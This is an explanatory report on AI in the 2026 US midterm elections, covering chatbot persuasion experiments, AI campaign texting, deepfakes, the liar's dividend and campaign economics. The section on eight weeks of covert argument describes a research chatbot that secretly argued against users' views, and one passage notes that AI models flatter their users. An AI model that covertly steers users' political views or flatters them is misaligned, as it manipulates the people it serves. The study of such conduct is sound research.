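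Harris and Trump were unusually well known, so a chatbot might sway voters more when promoting an obscure candidate for Congress. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In both countries and the US, chatting with AI moved people towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

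Macdonald (2026) describes a chatbot that improved voters' understanding of issues but had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. The chatbot was meant to inform people, so this is weak evidence of how a chatbot that campaigns for a candidate would affect them.

### Chatbots compared with real campaign ads

The most direct evidence on the apparent conflict comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They randomly assigned 5,267 people to watch a real 30- to 60-second campaign ad, talk to a chatbot, or do neither. The topics were college tuition for illegal immigrants, bathroom access for transgender people and the minimum wage.

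The ads and the chatbot increased support for the policies by almost exactly the same amount, and the difference had a standard error of about one percentage point. The ads did slightly better on a finer five-point scale. In another experiment, the chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 points. Both also affected a broader measure of immigration views, and more than half of each of those effects remained five weeks later.

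Even ordinary videos about a policy can persuade many people when researchers make sure they watch. Comparing a chatbot's effect on people's views of a policy with an ad's effect on their choice in a Senate race therefore overstates the advantage of conversation.

But the chatbots in those experiments were weaker than current ones. They ran on Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 and typically wrote fewer than 300 words in an entire conversation, whereas the AI that beat the debaters wrote about 294 words in each message. A current model that wrote messages that long would probably have beaten the ads too.

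Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of getting people to take part. It was $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods. But a campaign can show an ad to millions of people far more easily than it can get them to talk to a chatbot.

### Which features of a conversation persuade people

Tests have given little support to the idea that chatbots succeed because they answer each person's own doubts, while everyone sees the same ad. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic AI-written message with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive ones designed to make people think harder about the issue. Neither the tailored nor the interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than the generic one. Science News similarly reports that the most persuasive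 chatbots gave the most information and didn't need to cater to people's individual beliefs.

The evidence is much stronger for the amount of information. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced much longer replies almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI limited to about the debaters' message length and writing speed. It was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

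The limit also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. A 30-second ad has room for perhaps 75 spoken words, too few for many claims, accurate or false.

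This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The limit changed the length of the messages, the waiting time and the number of claims at once, and the comparison across groups is only a correlation. A long list of facts might also persuade people simply because it looks like a strong case.

Researchers have tested the role of attention less directly. The limited AI kept people talking for about as many turns as the unlimited one, so longer conversations don't explain the AI's advantage. In the experiment with real campaign ads, the chatbot's supposed advantage disappeared when people had to watch the ads, which suggests that attention matters a great deal in that comparison. None of these experiments presented the same argument both as an ad and as a conversation while leaving people free to ignore either one.

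### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, examined what happens when people choose what to talk about with a chatbot. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, mostly Californians, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only when it fit naturally, and at most once per conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

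| | Covert argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Change on a three-question index (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The one-point change alone was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The index is more precise, and the covert effect on it was just large enough to distinguish from zero in the planned one-sided test.

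The effect was small partly because many users never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to the platform, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. Overall, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

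The rarity of these arguments can't explain the whole gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If only people who received an argument were affected, the average effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

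The covert arguments were also weaker, with about 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing probably mattered too, because people answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation but had seen some of the covert arguments weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to raise basic income within a day of the survey, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, though these people may have differed from the others. The researchers cancelled a planned second survey, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

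The setting nevertheless favoured persuasion more than ordinary life does. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic partly because few Americans have firm views on it. They expected smaller effects in a prominent election. Even with the restrained instructions, users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which would be a disadvantage for any company that tried this.

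Elections come up even less often than the economy. About 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, Claude's developer, showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. That could still be many requests, because so many people use chatbots, but most users gave an AI company few chances to influence their vote.

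### AI texts from campaigns in 2026

Campaigns can start conversations with voters by text message. A Republican strategist says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. It is unclear how many campaigns have used AI this way, partly because many didn't want to publicise it. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 was roughly halfway to its target of 100 for the year.

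Another company, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by then, which led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. One of its partners said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange at least ten texts, which is 0.5–2% of recipients. These figures come from a company that sells the product, but even by its count, few recipients have conversations like those in the experiments.

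The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in the spring. A Democratic-aligned political committee hired Convos to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Convos messaged more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Its chatbot targeted voters identified as undecided and introduced itself as a virtual assistant, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose this in the first message.

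CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that by late October a growing number of campaigns were trying AI texts. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI." A single system could hold thousands of conversations a day.

In December 2023, an AI caller named Ashley phoned thousands of Pennsylvania voters for Shamaine Daniels, a congressional candidate. Ashley's developers said Daniels's campaign was the first in the world to use interactive AI calls, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). NPR's account of the industry in 2026 covers texts, so it doesn't show how common AI calls had become.

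Neither NPR nor KSL reports a measured effect of the texts on votes. CBS News says early research suggests the approach can work, but an effect on study participants may not carry over to people who can ignore a text. Taylor won by a large margin, but that is little evidence of the chatbot's effect, just as James Talarico's victory in Texas is little evidence of the effect of deepfakes.

If 3% of the people in 10,000 conversations switched to the campaign's candidate, the campaign would gain 300 voters. If a million people saw an ad instead and one in 800 switched, which is Kalla and Broockman's best guess for campaign contact in general elections, it would gain 1,250. The ad would win more votes even though the conversations would be 24 times as persuasive per person. This example leaves out the difference in cost and any effect of the first text on people who read it but didn't reply.

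Even a campaign that wanted to measure the effect would have difficulty doing so. It could text 500,000 of a million voters, chosen at random, and not the rest. If 1% of those it texted had a conversation and 3% of them switched, support among everyone it texted would rise by 0.03 percentage points. The smallest detectable effect with groups that large is about 0.28 points, and because ballots are secret, the campaign would have to survey all million voters to measure it.

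A campaign could learn more by waiting until 10,000 people had replied, then randomly giving half of them an AI conversation and the other half a short standard answer. If all 10,000 answered a later survey, the campaign could detect an effect as small as about 3 points.

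## Effects on trust rather than votes

Experts who spoke to CNA after the election thought AI-generated ads had done their damage through division and lost trust rather than by changing votes. Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI programme at Stanford Law School, had raised a more specific concern two months earlier in an interview with Walker (2026) for *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. He worried more that dishonest people would dismiss real recordings as deepfakes than that AI would dupe people.

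"Lost trust" can mean several things, some better supported than others. Experiments show fairly clearly that a deepfake can mislead people and hurt a politician's reputation for a few days. They also show that people sometimes doubt real footage. There is much less evidence that AI has weakened confidence in elections or made the parties dislike each other more.

### False beliefs about a candidate

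Barari and colleagues found that deepfakes misled people about as often as false stories in text or audio did. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports a similar result from an Irish experiment. Researchers invented damaging stories about two politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, and mixed them with true news. They presented the invented stories as video, audio or text, then asked participants whether they remembered the events. The deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text at creating false memories.

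Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found a bigger role for video. In this experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggested that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for them, while text-only fakes did not. It is unclear why the two studies disagree. Videos made with traditional editing also did this damage, so the result supports worrying about fake video in general more than about AI. However, AI allows far more people to make such videos.

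Obvious jokes can also create false beliefs. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that many people mistake parody for real content because they are scrolling quickly. If she is right, some Texans may have believed that James Talarico really sang in the ad.

### Fakes that people recognise

A viewer can know that a video is fake and still think less of the person in it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that the bad feelings may remain. Decent experimental evidence supports this, although the effect seems short-lived.

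*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran over one week in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Americans saw either a real speech by Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi or a deepfake in which she sympathised with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. Dutch participants saw either a real speech by Sybrand Buma, a moderate politician, or a deepfake in which he gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

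Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the real speeches, but the deepfakes still lowered their opinions of both politicians. Most of this effect had faded by the end of the week. Fact-checks made participants even less likely to believe the deepfakes but did not improve their opinions of the politicians. This conflicts with the title of Dan's paper, according to which fact-checks can reduce the harm.

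A campaign could keep a deepfake's effect from fading by showing it repeatedly until election day. Seeing the Pelosi video twice did more damage than seeing it once, though it didn't make her words more believable.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people can disregard a video they know is fake in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They filmed an actor playing a local official who admits to taking a bribe, and made a deepfake of the same scene. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. A later experiment used a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. The table shows the percentage of participants who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

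| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 87 | 63 | 47 |
| Bribe, real | 90 | 82 | 66 |
| Meat, deepfake | 88 | – | 56 |
| Meat, real | 83 | – | 79 |

When loud background noise hid the official's confession, only 10% thought he was guilty because of the video, so the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Some people may have disbelieved the warning, but that can't explain all of the remaining effect. Among viewers of the meat deepfake who had read the warning and agreed that the video was fake, half still relied on it to find her guilty.

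These percentages probably overstate what would happen in an election. The official and the influencer were fictional, and participants knew almost nothing else about them. People judging an invented character may treat the video as part of the story, even when told it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this possibility. The groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people each.

The Russian videos about Talarico instead showed a supposed witness accusing someone else. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a deepfake of that kind and found that giving people extra reasons to doubt the witness did not make a warning about the video more effective.

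### Doubts about real footage

The table's results for real videos are relevant to Persily's worry. In the bribe experiment, 90% of people relied on a real confession to find the official guilty, but only 66% did when falsely told it was a deepfake. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the 95% interval for that drop is wide, from about 6 to 42 points. For the influencer's real confession, the drop was only 4 points, which could easily be chance. Participants in that experiment were no more likely to think the real video was fake after reading the warning, so calling something a deepfake doesn't always convince people.

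The general warning made people less sure of the official's guilt on a seven-point scale, but not significantly more likely to think his real confession was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings for this reason. News coverage about deepfakes might have a similar effect on voters who have never seen one.

People who expect a fake often suspect real videos too. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers showed participants four real videos and one deepfake, and told them that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake alone. Nearly half selected more than one video, so they called at least one real video fake.

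People are also more likely to suspect that a video is fake if it hurts their own side. Barari and colleagues found that people often mistook a real video for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, although he had posted it himself.

Doubts about one video may matter less than they seem to. In an experiment with 788 people, Marquart, of the University of Copenhagen, tested the effect of calling a real video misinformation or disinformation. The accusation made participants find the video less credible for at least three days, but it didn't change their views on the policy the video was about. They found the accusation of disinformation, the stronger charge, less believable than the accusation of misinformation.

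Persily also thought that people surrounded by artificial media might stop caring what is true, which is harder to test. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of political recordings in Sudan, sorted online comments by whether they expressed trust, and included a category for people who thought it didn't matter whether the footage was real. Such people evidently exist, but counting comments can't show whether AI made them indifferent.

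### Politicians who call real evidence fake

If voters doubt real footage, a politician caught doing something embarrassing can falsely claim AI made the recording. Researchers call the benefit of such a lie the liar's dividend. The best evidence on it is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments run with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022.

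Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was in office or running for it. In two of the experiments, some participants watched the video and others read a transcript. The politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed that it is hard to know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each version raised support for the politician compared with silence.

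| Version of the claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Opponents are to blame | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

The effects on people who read a transcript were large for a single statement. In 2021, about 44% of them opposed the politician when he or she stayed silent, compared with 32–34% when the politician claimed the story was fake. With roughly 400 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is 6 or 7 points.

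Persily worries mainly about recordings, but politicians' false denials of those mostly failed. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video too believable for a politician to gain much by denying it. The wording may also explain part of the difference between video and text. The politician said that the written story was false but that the video was a deepfake, and the second claim is harder to believe because someone would have had to make the deepfake.

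These results may also be out of date. In February 2021, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, and by November 2022 that share had fallen to 8%. Video fakes have become much better since then, so a claim that a real video is AI-generated should now sound more plausible. The only significant result for video came from the later experiment, and this might be an early sign of that change. But that experiment also took place just after an election, when party feeling was strong, and used a different recruitment method.

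It is less clear how much of the dividend depends on AI. In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation worked better than apologising and at least as well as a plain denial. If a plain denial works about as well, politicians could have gained most of the dividend long before deepfakes. A separate experiment found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

Politicians were claiming that real recordings were fake before generative AI was common. Schiff and colleagues cite Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real.

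There seems to be no well-documented case from the 2026 midterms of a candidate falsely claiming that real footage was AI-generated. The prominent denials, such as Talarico's, concerned material that was fake. In the closest case, according to The Texas Tribune, when critics accused Jasmine Crockett of using AI to create a crowd of supporters in an ad, her campaign praised the "real craft" behind the ad but did not say whether it had used AI.

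The shortage of cases is some evidence that the liar's dividend didn't play a major role in the campaign. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because journalists can only expose a false claim that a recording is fake if they can prove the recording is real. A politician who casts doubt on a genuine leaked phone call with no other witnesses might never be counted.

### Division between the parties

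A deepfake could make supporters of each party angrier with the other side without changing anyone's vote. Russia's operators apparently wanted something like this, but that isn't evidence that they succeeded.

The Pelosi experiment suggests that a deepfake can even reduce division between the parties. The video lowered her ratings most among people who had supported her, while her opponents already rated her low and barely changed their ratings. For example, if Democrats rated her 70 out of 100 on average and Republicans rated her 15, a deepfake that reduced the Democratic average to 65 would shrink the gap from 55 points to 50. The video didn't change participants' views of the Capitol riot.

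But the gap in ratings of the target is only one measure of division. A Democrat who saw the fake Talarico rewriting the Bible might like him as much as before but despise the Republicans who made it. To detect that, researchers would have to tell participants which party made a deepfake and then ask how they felt about that party. Division could also grow if each party's supporters refused to believe different real videos. Barari and colleagues warn that deepfakes may increase polarisation even though they are no more deceptive than other fakes.

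### Trust in the media and in elections

*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of earlier experiments, cites evidence that seeing a deepfake can make people trust news and social media less. Schiff and colleagues expected politicians' false claims of misinformation to reduce trust in the media too, but generally found no drop.

Their null result makes a large drop after one false claim unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. Nobody knows whether small drops would add up over a campaign or fade within a week, as most of the damage to Pelosi's reputation did.

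Confidence in elections has received less attention. Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca (2025) registered an experiment with about 3,500 Australians, *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*, to test how the use of AI affects views of an election's integrity and support for democracy. The registration contains no results. Even clear results might not apply to the United States, where many voters already had strong opinions about whether elections were honest.

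### What voters told pollsters in 2026

In March, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to a Marist poll cited by FiftyPlusOne. In October, *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reported on a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research. About an hour later, an updated version of the article raised the figure in the headline to 43%.

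Either figure is a poor measure of deception. People can report that an ad fooled them only if they later found out, so anyone still fooled would answer no. Others may have mistaken a real ad for a fake. In the Utah experiment, viewers called real videos deepfakes about as often as they did AI-generated ones. The poll is better evidence of suspicion, which is itself a kind of distrust.

Voters also strongly disapproved of deepfakes. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on a survey of 1,568 likely voters for the foundation of the political consultants' trade association. In the survey, 95% said it was unacceptable to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 93% objected even if the video carried a notice. For using AI to imitate a campaign's own candidate, the figures were 84% without a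 notice and 80% with one.

In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a May survey of 1,000 adults, 44.7% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI to write things like websites, ads and canvassing scripts. 11.0% said more likely, and 44.3% said it would make no difference.

Experiments that put AI labels on ads found much smaller effects than these answers suggest. If only one in ten of the 44.7% actually abandoned a candidate they would otherwise have supported, the candidate would lose about 4.5% of all voters, several times what an ordinary ad gains.

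One reason for the difference is that a survey question mentions only the candidate's use of AI, while a real ballot also shows the candidate's party. Many of those who said "less likely" would never have voted for the candidate, and others may have gone from very likely to slightly less so. Respondents can also disapprove without consequence, whereas a Republican who wants to punish a Republican candidate has to help a Democrat or stay at home. Finally, respondents learn from the question that the campaign used AI, which many voters would never notice.

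The Texas Senate race shows that people can object to fake campaign videos and still vote for a candidate who publishes one. Ken Paxton won about 43% of the vote after publishing his fake video of Talarico. If Texans shared the national view, at most 5% of them found such videos acceptable. Even if all of those people voted for Paxton, about 88% of his voters would have objected to that kind of video. Many had probably never seen his, and others may have excused it because it drew on Talarico's real remarks.

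### How much of the distrust comes from AI

Sceptics can point out that Americans were distrustful long before they saw an AI-generated ad. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 survey, taken years before campaigns could easily generate video, in which 89% said they came across made-up news at least sometimes and 90% said altered videos and images caused confusion. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* argues that much of the popular fear of political deepfakes rests on speculation.

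The 2026 surveys don't separate AI from older causes of distrust either. In *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 43% of respondents had trouble working out whether what candidates said was true, and 37% found it difficult to know whether information was true in general. Candidates can mislead people in an ordinary speech, so the first figure might have been just as high without AI. When asked about AI's future effect on how they get information, 47% were more concerned than excited and 11% were more excited than concerned, but this doesn't show that AI has already reduced their trust.

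Polls of this size also can't reliably detect a modest change. AP-NORC interviewed 1,036 adults, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. If AI-generated ads had reduced trust by 1 or 2 points since the previous election, comparing two such polls probably wouldn't reveal the drop, and even if it did, it wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

Researchers could ask the same people about trust before and after a campaign, then compare television markets that had many AI-generated ads with markets that had few. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 39,000 people in each group, or nearly 10,000 if the earlier answers accounted for three quarters of the variation in the later ones. Even then, the comparison would measure only the effect of living in a market with more of the ads. Persily's argument depends on people knowing that any video could be fake, and by 2022 most Americans in the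 experiments already knew about deepfakes. Someone in a state with no AI-generated ads could have read about the fake Talarico and begun to doubt real videos. If distrust spreads that way, it would also affect people in the markets with few ads, and the design would miss much of the harm.

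## Why campaigns keep making AI ads

An AI-generated ad can make sense even if it persuades no better than an ordinary one, because it is quicker and usually cheaper to make. The saving is large for a state legislative candidate but tiny for the groups that bought most of the airtime in 2026, so those groups probably had other reasons. Strategists mention several, but there is little published evidence for most of them.

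### Production costs and airtime

The Republican ad firm FP1 Strategies used AI to make "Name That Nancy", a 30-second spot for a super PAC in South Carolina's primary for governor. The ad is a fake game show in which contestants guess whether a quote came from Nancy Mace, a Republican, or Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat. AI generated the studio, the audience and the contestants. Trent Wisecup, a partner at FP1, said in the Campaigns & Elections article *‘A Parody Tool’* that the work took a day and that the client paid only the firm's production fee. Filming the ad would have required actors, a set and perhaps a week of shooting.

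Wisecup didn't say how large the fee was, and few prices are public. David Naffis, who runs the AI ad company Adwave, put entry-level production "in the hundreds of dollars" in Campaigns & Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026). He sells such ads, and an agency would charge more. Conventional ads cost from around $1,000 to "significantly more", according to Todd Belt of George Washington University, as reported by the news-summary site Political Bytes (2026). The upper end is vague because the price depends on the ad's length, cast, location and deadline, as Beverly Boy's *Political TV Spot Production Cost in 2026* explains.

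Suppose a campaign could make an ad with AI for $500 or film it for $20,000, and that twice the airtime wins twice the votes. If the campaign has B dollars in total for making and airing the ad, the AI version wins at least as many votes if it is at least (B − 20,000) / (B − 500) times as persuasive per viewing.

| Total budget for the ad | Left for airtime if filmed | Left for airtime if made with AI | How much less persuasive the AI version can be and still break even |
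|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $29,500 | 66% |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $49,500 | 39% |
| $200,000 | $180,000 | $199,500 | 10% |
| $620,000 | $600,000 | $619,500 | 3% |

The two larger budgets are realistic for 2026. A group in Oklahoma spent over $200,000 on television time for the ad that showed a candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, according to *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (Raw Story, 2026). Spending on all known AI-generated ads averaged about $620,000 per ad by mid-October, based on totals in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

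If the two versions are equally persuasive, AI is the better choice in every row. For a campaign with $620,000 to spend, the $19,500 saved buys only 3% more airtime. That would win about 100 votes, at the $200 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimated for Senate races. For a campaign with $30,000, the saving nearly triples the airtime.

A rich campaign also can't tell whether it has made the right choice. If an ordinary ad gains 1 point in a survey and the AI version is 3% less effective, the difference is 0.03 points. An experiment would need over 40 million people in each group to detect that reliably. The candidate with $30,000 doesn't need such precision, because the AI version could lose more than half its effect and still win more votes.

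These results depend on the assumed price of filming. If filming cost $100,000, the AI version in the last row could be 16% less persuasive and still break even. Production costs would hardly matter to anyone buying television time if filming cost $1,000, Belt's figure.

Cost is therefore a strong reason for small campaigns to use AI. Naffis wrote that a state assembly candidate with a total budget of $200,000 often couldn't justify the cost of producing two television ads. Airtime has also become easier to buy in small amounts. According to the ad price guide from his company, Adwave, some streaming services accept orders as small as $50, while broadcast stations often require at least $5,000. But lower production costs explain little of the $187 million in Deck's headline, because most of that money came from sponsors who could easily have paid a film crew.

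### Speed and scenes that nobody could film

A campaign can use AI to make an ad answering an attack or a news story within hours, while a filmed ad may take weeks. An ad's effect on voters also tends to fade quickly, so a new ad is more useful in the last few days before the election. Nobody seems to have measured how many votes campaigns gain from the extra speed.

A week after the election, Wisecup wrote in *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026) that AI had added "significant hours" to his working week. He used to write a script that a client would approve in about five minutes. Now he revises it until Google's Gemini gives it a perfect grade, then asks Anthropic's Claude for a second opinion because AI models tend to flatter their users. This is consistent with his earlier account of AI saving time, because it removed the week of filming and he chose to put more time into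 the script. A campaign in a hurry could skip the extra revisions.

Well-funded groups may use AI less to save money than to put opponents in scenes they would never agree to film. Nearly half of the AI-generated ads known by mid-October showed synthetic versions of real politicians, according to Raw Story. One Republican super PAC ad portrayed Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat, as the last guest at a birthday party, picking at leftover cake while his hosts wished he would leave. Viewers can understand the ad's argument about his long career within seconds. A hired lookalike would probably have been less convincing.

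Michael Franz of the Wesleyan Media Project found the Brown ad impressive. He told Shuham (2026), in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*, that persuasion often depends on an ad's "emotional punch" and that AI offers creative ways to deliver it. Alexander Coppock's experiments don't support the link between emotion and persuasion. He told Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, that the ads he tested produced very different emotional reactions, but that these reactions didn't correlate with how well the ads changed minds.

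Despite Coppock's finding, invented scenes might help by making an ad easier to remember or stopping people from skipping it. Experiments that require people to watch can't measure the effect on skipping. But how strongly an ad makes people feel is probably a poor way for strategists to judge whether it will win votes.

### Press coverage, sharing and donations

Josh Bramlett of the University of Alabama told Rahmanan that an outrageous ad can earn national news coverage that the campaign doesn't pay for. Her own article is an example. Its first sentence repeats the accusation in Ken Paxton's video, that James Talarico believes God created six genders, and attributes it to the ad. The article doesn't say that AI generated the video until the next paragraph, so a reader who stopped after the first sentence would have seen Paxton's message without learning this.

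This coverage is worth less than its size suggests. Texas has about a tenth of the country's population, so most readers of a national story can't vote there. Many of the stories also identified the video as fake, and some quoted Talarico's reply. No one knows whether Paxton gained or lost from the exchange.

Campaigns can still reasonably gamble on getting free attention because each AI ad costs so little to make. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, posted at least 22 AI attack ads between April and mid-October. At $500 each, 22 ads would have cost $11,000 to make. If one made the evening news and the rest went unnoticed, his campaign might reasonably have considered the money well spent, even if the coverage didn't win him votes.

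AI ads may also bring in donations. *Generative AI in Political Advertising* (LaChapelle and Tucker, 2023) pointed out that most digital campaigning aims to get existing supporters to act, such as by giving money or turning out to vote. Ten donations of $50 would cover the cost of a $500 video posted on X, even if it changed no votes. FiftyPlusOne suggested that the videos of Spencer Pratt in Los Angeles worked more by exciting influencers who already supported him than by changing votes.

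AI-generated ads may plausibly help campaigns raise money, but no campaign seems to have published figures for how much one raised. Paxton's campaign had raised far less than Talarico's by mid-October, though many other things affected both totals. An attack can also bring in money for its target, and Talarico used Paxton's deepfake to rally his followers on Instagram within days.

### Many versions of an ad

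With AI, a campaign can afford to show small business owners an ad about the economy, show pensioners one about health care, and translate both into Spanish. Naffis says a campaign that used to make two or three main ads for a whole election can now make dozens of variations.

Evidence that narrow tailoring wins more votes is weak. Argyle and colleagues found that AI-written messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Naffis himself warns against making too many versions, because in his experience performance depends mostly on how clear the message is. LaChapelle and Tucker warned that an AI tool might make inconsistent promises to different groups without the campaign noticing.

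Industry claims about ad volume can also make the targeting sound more precise than it was. Campaigns & Elections' *3 Steps to Smarter Political Advertising* describes an agency that used AI to expand a campaign to 400 ads, which covered more than 100 candidates, an average of fewer than four ads each.

A better reason to make many versions is that the campaign can test them and spend its money on the best one. Suppose ten ads have true effects that average 1 point, with a standard deviation of half a point, about the spread that Hewitt and colleagues found in ordinary campaign ads. If the campaign could identify the best of the ten with certainty, that ad's effect would average about 1.8 points.

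Real tests are much less certain. If the campaign showed each ad to 1,000 people, the winning ad's effect would average about 1.2 points, because a mediocre ad would often win by luck. Even so, a gain of 0.2 points would be equivalent to 20% more airtime, or about $120,000 for an ad with a $620,000 budget. That is about six times the production saving in the earlier example. The gain would be smaller for ten versions of one script, which presumably differ less than ten separate ads, and recruiting 10,000 people might well cost more than making the ads.

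The benefit disappears if the campaign chooses ads by a measure unrelated to persuasion. Bramlett described campaigns that make dozens of digital variations to see which get the most engagement. If engagement predicts persuasion as poorly as emotional reactions do, the winning ad will have an average effect of 1 point, the same as an ad picked at random.

Some strategists test ads on simulated voters instead of real ones. Wisecup creates an AI man and an AI woman who represent the voters his candidate needs, gives them jobs and home towns, and tries out ads on them. He thinks the results rival those of the best focus groups he has attended. Axios reports that Republicans also use Aaru, a platform that simulates groups of voters and predicts how they will respond to ads. These tests cost little, but their value depends on whether the simulated voters react like real ones. The Democratic fundraising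 firm Authentic tried simulating donors with AI but dropped the tool because the simulations relied on stereotypes about "coastal folks and people of color", its chief executive told Shuham.

### Why Democrats mostly avoided AI-generated ads

Many Democrats were happy to work with AI but apparently didn't want to show it to voters. In a survey that the American Association of Political Consultants ran in early 2026, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones said they used AI every day. The gap in AI-generated ads was far wider. By mid-October, Republicans had bought 81% of the known ones and Democrats 12%.

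Democrats had reason to be more careful than Republicans, because their voters like AI less. In a Siena and *New York Times* poll in May, cited by FiftyPlusOne, 42% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans called AI "mostly bad". Many Democrats also campaigned for stricter rules for AI. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project said that a party risks its reputation by using a tool it wants to regulate.

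President Trump's White House often posted AI-generated images and videos, giving other Republicans an example to follow. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, released a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff saying he had only seen a farm on Instagram. When Ossoff's campaign called the ad deceptive, Collins replied that his team was "doing it just like the White House".

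Party organisations reinforced the difference between Republicans and Democrats. The National Republican Senatorial Committee made AI-generated ads, while the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Gemini for tasks such as coding. In a course taken by more than 1,000 people, the National Democratic Training Committee, which trains candidates, advised against fake videos of opponents.

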